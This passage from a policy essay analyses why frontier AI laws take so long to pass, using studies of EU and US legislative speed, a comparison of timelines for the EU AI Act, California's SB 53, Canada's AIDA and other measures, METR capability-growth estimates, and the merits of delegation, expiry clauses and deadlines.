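The studies reach the same conclusion about majority voting, which is impressive given how much they differ on other questions. The first four studies in the table also find that a larger role for Parliament slows lawmaking. The evidence on enlargement is too mixed to show that having more member states causes delay by itself.

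Enlargement might have little effect on delay because countries have to accept existing EU law before they join, and current members can refuse to admit a country whose views would cause constant trouble. In Tsebelis's terms, many new members are probably absorbed, because their positions lie between those of existing ones. Enlargement may also affect the content of laws. *European Union Decision Making* (2010), a study of 120 disputed issues after the EU's eastern enlargement, reports early evidence that outcomes had moved closer to the status quo.

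### Urgency, elections and package deals

Voting rules cannot explain why some laws take much longer than others under the same procedure. In *Time is of the essence*, Kirpsza (2022) examined these differences using 599 controversial laws that the Commission proposed under codecision between 1999 and 2009.

| Feature of the negotiation | Effect on its length |
|---|---|
| The proposal is urgent | Shorter |
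| A European election is coming | Shorter |
| Negotiators trade concessions within one proposal | Shorter |
| Negotiators tie several proposals together | Longer |
| The two chief negotiators are far apart ideologically | Longer |

The chief negotiators are the member who leads for Parliament and the government that holds the Council presidency. Their importance suggests that some delay depends on who holds these posts.

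The result on elections supports the view that the 2024 election helped speed up the AI Act. An election is a fairly soft deadline in the EU because a proposal can survive it, unlike a bill in Congress. An election can also slow bargaining if one side expects to gain from it, as many Democrats in Congress did in 2026.

The finding on packages fits the trouble Canada had when it put AI and privacy in one bill. However, delay could also lead to packages, since negotiators may tie together proposals that are already stuck. Kirpsza also included only proposals that became law. The study may therefore overstate how well deadlines work, because it leaves out proposals that missed an election and then died.

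A newer study, *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026), covers 2,139 legislative files from 1999 to 2024, including pending proposals. The adopted laws took 21 months on average, and a tenth took more than three years. The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to adoption, which puts it in that slowest tenth. Most of the other laws passed through the same institutions, so the number of veto players cannot explain why the AI Act took longer than they did.

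Bressanelli and colleagues also found that proposals moved faster, mainly in the early stages, when national leaders named them as priorities at a summit. Laws that responded to a crisis, such as the pandemic or the invasion of Ukraine, also passed faster, but the leaders' attention did not account for this, so ministers and members of Parliament apparently hurried on their own. An AI accident might have a similar effect, though in the crises studied governments mostly had a clear problem to solve, and after an accident they could disagree about its cause.

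### Do early informal agreements save time?

Since 1999, Parliament and the Council have been able to pass a codecision law at first reading, usually after agreeing on the text in trilogues. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average and those agreed at second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Parliament counted 973 trilogue meetings in that term.

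Easy laws are more likely to finish at first reading, so first-reading laws would be faster on average even if trilogues saved no time. The 22-month difference is therefore not a reliable measure of the time an early agreement saves. The AI Act was agreed at first reading, yet it took nearly as long as the average law that needed a second reading.

Toshkov and Rasmussen made a fairer comparison by looking only at the length of the first reading. Their main data covered 899 proposals from 1999 to 2009. First readings that ended in an early agreement lasted 11.2 months on average, compared with 9.6 months for laws that went on to a second reading. Most of that difference disappeared when the two researchers allowed for a general slowdown after 2004.

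In a smaller sample of 45 prominent and disputed laws, the gap was much larger. An early agreement lengthened the first reading by about 46% to 55%, or roughly six months on an average of twelve. The analysis could account for disagreement over each law because an earlier research project had interviewed experts about what each government and Parliament wanted. But 45 laws is a small number, and the negotiators chose whether to seek an early agreement.

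Early agreements still save time overall because the institutions skip one or two later stages. The saving is less than the time those stages would have taken, because much of the bargaining happens earlier instead.

Closer supervision of Parliament's negotiators may offset some of the time saved. First readings of every kind grew 28% longer in the term that began in 2004, the year Parliament adopted guidelines on how its negotiators should obtain mandates and report back. The EU also admitted ten countries that year, so the guidelines may not be the cause.

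### Evidence from the United States

Research on Congress mostly measures how much legislation passes and seldom how long it takes. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted 267 important laws from 1946 to 1990. Congress passed an average of 12.8 per two-year term when one party held both chambers and the presidency, and 11.7 when control was divided. The small difference supports Krehbiel's claim that gridlock occurs under both unified and divided government.

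But a count of laws leaves out what Congress failed to pass, just as an average can leave out pending proposals. In *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999), Sarah Binder instead used newspaper editorials to list the issues on the public agenda and measured the share on which Congress did not act. By this measure, divided government did increase gridlock, but conflict within Congress, including differences between the House and the Senate, was perhaps even more important.

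Binder's result is mildly encouraging for supporters of a federal frontier AI law. One party will control both chambers from January 2027, which should reduce disagreement between them, though the president will still belong to the other party.

Jason and Susan Yackee examined decades of rules from the US Interior Department in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found that the department kept issuing rules in large numbers and finished most of them fairly quickly. They found only weak and mixed evidence for what some American lawyers call ossification, the argument that public comment, cost reviews and the threat of lawsuits have made detailed rules so slow to write that agencies avoid writing them.

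This agrees with the history of the EU's code of practice, where wide consultation added little delay. But records of finished rules cannot show how many rules agencies gave up on before proposing them, and the ossification argument is mainly about those abandoned rules.

### Why frontier AI laws may behave differently

Most of the EU data covers routine business. Farming accounts for about a third of the proposals König studied, and most proposals in the sample passed within 150 days. An estimate based mainly on farm prices and customs duties may be a poor guide to a law that creates a new field of regulation. Frontier AI laws are usually both new and complex, and Kirpsza reports that Steffen Hurka and Maximilian Haag found that such laws take significantly longer.

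Governments' positions on frontier AI also change quickly. König measured disagreement on the date of each proposal, which is reasonable if governments know from the start what they want. The dispute over foundation models began more than two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so a measure taken at the start would have missed it.

The European figures may not apply to other legislatures. The Council adopted 76% of the proposals in König's study, an unusually high share. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, and it has little reason to propose one that the governments will reject. In the US Congress, any member can introduce a bill and most bills fail, so a factor that only delays a proposal in the EU might prevent a bill from passing in Congress.

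Finally, these studies measure the time from formal proposal to adoption. They would therefore leave out Britain's promised frontier AI bill, which the government has not introduced. They would count the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules as a fast law, although its main effect was to make other duties start later.

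## Comparing the timelines and testing whether delay is structural

The table below gives several dates for each case. Each timeline starts when a government or legislator formally proposes a text. "Unfinished" means unfinished as of early December 2026.

| Case | First official text | Final passage | Entry into force | First duty on frontier developers | Who must consent | Highest threshold | Outcome |
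|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023, for public services only | Seven agencies under one party leadership | Joint agreement | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | After May 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026, with most enforcement suspended | Assembly and president | Simple majority | In force |
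| EU's 2026 amendment | 19 November 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 27 July 2026 | None added | Commission, Parliament and Council | Qualified majority | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Two chambers and governor | Majority of members | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | None | None | None | Two chambers and governor | Majority of members | Vetoed |
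| Council of Europe convention | January 2023 | 17 May 2024 | Pending | None specific to them | 46 member states, then each state that ratifies | Consensus in practice | Unfinished |
| EU's AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Commission, Parliament and Council | Qualified majority | In force |
| Canada's AIDA | 16 June 2022 | None | None | None | Two chambers | Simple majority | Lapsed |
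| US FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Pending | Pending | Pending | Two chambers and president | 60 of 100 senators | Unfinished |
| Britain's promised frontier bill | None | Pending | Pending | Pending | Two chambers | Simple majority | Unfinished |

New York and Illinois are missing because their institutions closely resemble California's.

The ranking changes if we measure from the first political promise. Promises are harder to date than bills, so the second column below also includes official requests for action and earlier failed bills as starting points. For the AI Act, the Council of the EU's *Timeline* goes back to October 2020, when national leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI. For the amendment, the starting point is November 2024, when the leaders called for a "simplification revolution", quoted by EEAS, that concerned EU rules in general.

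| Case | Months from first text to passage | Months from first promise, request or failed bill |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Under 7 | 22, from the text of February 2023 |
| EU's 2026 amendment | 7 | 20, from November 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 9 | 20, from SB 1047 |
| EU's AI Act | 37 | 44, from October 2020 |
| US FRONTIER Act | 4, unfinished | 37, unfinished, from Biden's 2023 executive order |
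| Britain's promised frontier bill | No text | 29, unfinished, from July 2024 |
| China's general AI law | No official text | At least 35, unfinished, from the 2023 legislative plan |

The AI Act took four times as long as SB 53 by the first clock and about twice as long by the second. The FRONTIER Act looks quick by the first clock only because it is new. By the second, the American and British efforts have already lasted longer than California's. The first clock is better for judging a procedure. The second is closer to how long the public has waited, but the result depends on which speech is the starting point.

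### The same institutions at different speeds

The number of veto players cannot explain why the AI Act took 30 months longer than its amendment, because the institutions and voting rules were the same for both.

An amendment is a smaller task than a new law, which explains part of the difference. Parliament did not decide which committees would lead its work on the AI Act until 1 December 2021, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Historic Timeline*. That was 224 days after the proposal, whereas the amendment took 222 days from proposal to final adoption. After the committees were chosen, members of Parliament proposed more than 3,000 changes to the committees' draft of the AI Act, the European Commission noted.

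The amendment does not seem to have passed faster because it had more support. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. That is 65% in favour, compared with 85% for the AI Act. This is only modest evidence, because a final vote measures how satisfied people were with the deal, not how far apart they were at the start.

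The August deadline probably mattered more. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the rest of the Commission's package, which had no such deadline, was still under negotiation after the AI part became law.

The amendment also shows that the EU can complete all the compulsory stages in about seven months when its institutions hurry. Those stages therefore probably took little more than seven of the AI Act's 37 months, even allowing for its longer text. Bodies that only advise need not add any time. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local governments, gave its opinion on the amendment on 7 May 2026, the day the negotiators reached their deal, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Most of the AI Act's remaining 30 months went on drafting and bargaining. Some of that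 time was structural too, because 27 governments and several party groups had to settle on a position.

California's legislature took about as long to pass SB 53 in 2025 as it had to pass SB 1047 in 2024, but only SB 53 became law. SB 1047 reached its final legislative vote in just under seven months, and SB 53 in just over eight. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts ten major revisions to SB 1047, but Newsom still would not sign it. He signed SB 53, which required less of developers.

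Newsom had the same veto in both years. That power was structural, but his use of it depended on what was in the bill. The comparison is imperfect because the federal government had also turned against AI regulation by 2025, which may have made a state law seem more necessary.

### Few veto players and many

In this sample, the number of veto players poorly predicts whether a law passes. Britain and China each have one veto player by Tsebelis's method. Britain has produced no frontier bill in 29 months. China issued a regulation in three months but has gone at least three years without the general law it planned. California and the federal government both have two chambers and an executive with a veto, but only California has passed a frontier law.

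The theory does better on speed. Of the four systems that passed domestic rules, China was fastest, followed by South Korea, California and the EU, which is roughly the order the theory predicts. But four cases would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, and two of these are doubtful because China's measures did not have to go through a legislature and South Korea left much of the difficult detail to a ministry. Without those two, the pattern rests on California being faster than the EU.

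### Testing the rival explanations

| Explanation for delay | Case that fits best | Case that fits worst |
|---|---|---|
| Many bodies must agree | EU technical standards, which experts drafted by consensus | Britain, where one party could pass a bill |
| Positions are far apart | US Senate talks of September 2026 | The AI Act's foundation model dispute, which negotiators settled within a month |
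| There is no deadline | The rest of the EU's 2025 package | EU technical standards, more than 14 months late despite a deadline |
| The executive is opposed | SB 1047 | Canada's AIDA, the government's own bill |
| Companies lobby against the law | The three-state paper of November 2023 | The ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 |
| The law is a low priority | Britain under Starmer | The US Congress in September 2026, with several bills and widespread alarm |
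| The technology changes | AIDA, which the government rewrote after ChatGPT | SB 53, which passed while models were improving quickly |

The second and fourth explanations are compatible with veto player theory. Tsebelis's theory already includes the distance between players, and a hostile president matters because the constitution gives presidents a veto. When Trump's opposition makes a frontier law unlikely, the delay depends on both his power to block the law and his wish to do so. A different president could end the delay without any change to the institutions.

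Executive opposition is the best supported of the six alternative explanations. It stopped SB 1047, probably helped to stop Utah's bill, and is the largest obstacle in Washington. It does not explain the outcome in Canada, where ministers wanted their bill but lost it, partly because of their own late amendments.

The distance between negotiators' positions is harder to judge because it depends on what the dispute is about. Chun and colleagues report that the EU's computing threshold of 10^25 operations was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, which Parliament and the Commission had reportedly wanted. When the dispute is about a number, negotiators can choose one in between, even if their proposals differ a hundredfold. They find it harder to compromise on whether federal law should override state law, because a middle position may satisfy neither side.

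It is easy to blame a delay on lobbying or low priority after the fact. Companies lobby on nearly every AI bill, so lobbying alone cannot explain why some bills stall and others pass. The lobbying explanation is most convincing when a government changes its position soon after companies press it to, as France and Germany apparently did in 2023. The low-priority explanation needs evidence other than the missing law, such as Kyle's 14 months as Britain's technology secretary without publishing even a consultation.

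Technical change probably delayed the EU less than people often assume. ChatGPT surprised European policymakers and forced large changes to the AI Act, as Chun and colleagues describe, but Parliament finished its position only six months after the Council. The delay also depends on how a bill is drafted. A bill that requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, as SB 53 did, needs less rewriting when a new model appears than one that describes the technology in detail.

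The ten cases in the first table cannot settle which of these explanations matters most. If each of the six alternatives is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. Several explanations also fit the same case, so a determined reader could make almost any of them look decisive.

The comparison also includes these cases because they are prominent. Most countries have never considered a frontier AI law, and some may have kept one off the agenda for the same reasons listed in the table. The cases are not independent either, because legislators copy from each other. Illinois took most of the duties in its law from California and New York, so it passed the law quickly partly because those states had passed theirs first. The paired comparisons are more reliable because they hold the institutions fixed, but there are only two.

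### Legislative time and the pace of AI

Eight months is fast for a new law, but AI changes a great deal in that time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of tasks a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

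At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. If the best model can do ten-hour tasks when a legislator introduces a bill, the best model eight months later can do tasks of about 47 hours. The other rows in the table run into 2027 or beyond, so their figures depend on the rate continuing.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill that passes in eight months | 8 | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
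| FRONTIER Act, from enactment to the first safety plans | At least 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| EU postponement of rules on sensitive uses | 16 | 4.4 | 22 times |
| Illinois law, from signature to the first required safety plans | 18 | 5 | 32 times |

Waiting periods written into a law can therefore add more delay than the months spent passing it. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could save as much time by shortening the one-year wait for the first safety plans as by avoiding several months in committee, though developers and the regulator need some time to prepare.

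The 3.6-month rate does not apply to earlier laws. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the group's original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the AI Act's 37 months spanned about five doublings.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. With an error of that size in the doubling time, a bill that takes eight months would span between 2.0 and 2.5 doublings.

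It is less clear what the measure means for regulation. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's records of its own use of AI show much slower progress on real tasks between June and October than METR's trend suggests. A horizon four times as long also doesn't make a model four times as dangerous. The calculation is best read as a warning that evidence from the first hearing on a bill may be badly out of date by the final vote.

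### When delay is useful

David Collingridge described the basic dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to control, but people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow", as quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the second half of the dilemma to groups that form around an established technology and have an interest in keeping it. Delay can change the positions of veto players, because a government whose economy depends on AI companies may tolerate less regulation than it once did.

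Chesterman (2023) concludes that the real question about emerging technologies is when to regulate them, not whether to. The first half of Collingridge's dilemma is the case for waiting, and the AI Act illustrates it. The long negotiation added duties on general-purpose models and gave outsiders time to improve the Act. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) describes how the first draft only required companies to tell people when a system was reading their emotions. Campaigners argued that the science behind such systems was unsound, and the final Act bans them at work and in education. But governments also had time to obtain exemptions for law enforcement.

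Vetoes also stop bad rules, and people on both sides of the AI debate have reason to value that. People who want strict state laws benefited when the US Senate removed the ten-year ban on them in 2025, and those who thought SB 1047 would damage the industry benefited from Newsom's veto.

Delay is useful only if someone learns something from it. AIDA waited five months for its first committee hearing, and the European Parliament spent seven months settling which committees would lead on the AI Act, but neither delay produced much evidence about AI. Some evidence will not appear however long legislators wait, because companies hold it. In November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.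 Should they be?* (2026). This is a strong argument for passing disclosure rules early, because the information they produce would make it worthwhile to wait before passing stricter rules.

How long legislators should wait also depends on how easily they can correct a mistake. Suppose a good rule is worth 1 a year compared with having no rule, and a bad one is worth −1. Legislators who act today have a 60% chance of choosing a good rule, and those who wait a year have an 80% chance. A rule chosen today is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a year on average, and a rule chosen after a year is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a year from then on.

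| Choice | Expected value over five years |
|---|---|
| Act today and never revise the rule | 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Wait a year, then act | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |
| Act today and revise the rule after a year | 0.2 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.6 |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the chance of an irreversible disaster during the year without a rule, which would favour acting sooner. Still, they show why Collingridge cared so much about keeping decisions correctable. Legislators lose little by starting early if a law is easy to revise, but they should be more careful about the first version if revision is nearly impossible. The many veto players who make a frontier AI law slow to pass can also stop anyone from fixing it.

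### Remedies and their cost in accountability

Delegated powers are the most direct way to make a law easier to correct. The legislature sets the aims and lets a ministry or regulator update the details. In the EU, the Commission can adopt some changes by itself, and they take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Opponents then have to assemble a majority to stop a change, instead of supporters having to assemble one to pass it.

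The drawback of delegation is that voters cannot directly remove the officials who make the decisions, and those officials can weaken a law as easily as strengthen it. South Korea's ministry, for example, used its decree to delay most penalties. This drawback is much smaller if a regulator can only adjust a computing threshold within limits set by the legislature than if it can decide which companies have duties at all.

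An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. It also solves the problem in the earlier worked example, where a modest law at 3 blocked a stricter one. If the law at 3 expires, the status quo returns to 0, and the most reluctant body will again accept anything up to 4. The draft Great American AI Act would have expired after three years.

But an expiry date also gives opponents a new veto. A body that opposes the law can end it by doing nothing, and no member has to cast a recorded vote for repeal. Companies may put off expensive changes if they expect the rules to lapse. Expiry is safer for a provision that its supporters can easily renew than for one that barely passed, so it is least suitable for contentious frontier rules.

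Deadlines work only when missing them has consequences. The EU's standards bodies missed theirs by more than a year and got more time. By contrast, the original duties would start if the 2026 amendment was late, and the Commission could write the rules itself if the code of practice was late.

A deadline with a default gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the default. It also leaves less time for scrutiny, and a bill that must pass by a certain day attracts unrelated provisions. The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images became law that way. Many people will welcome the ban, but the same method would also work for a provision that could not pass on its own.

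None of these remedies does much to speed up a first law. Legislators can write delegated powers, an expiry date or a binding deadline into a frontier AI bill, but the bill still needs the consent of every body that could have blocked it without those provisions.
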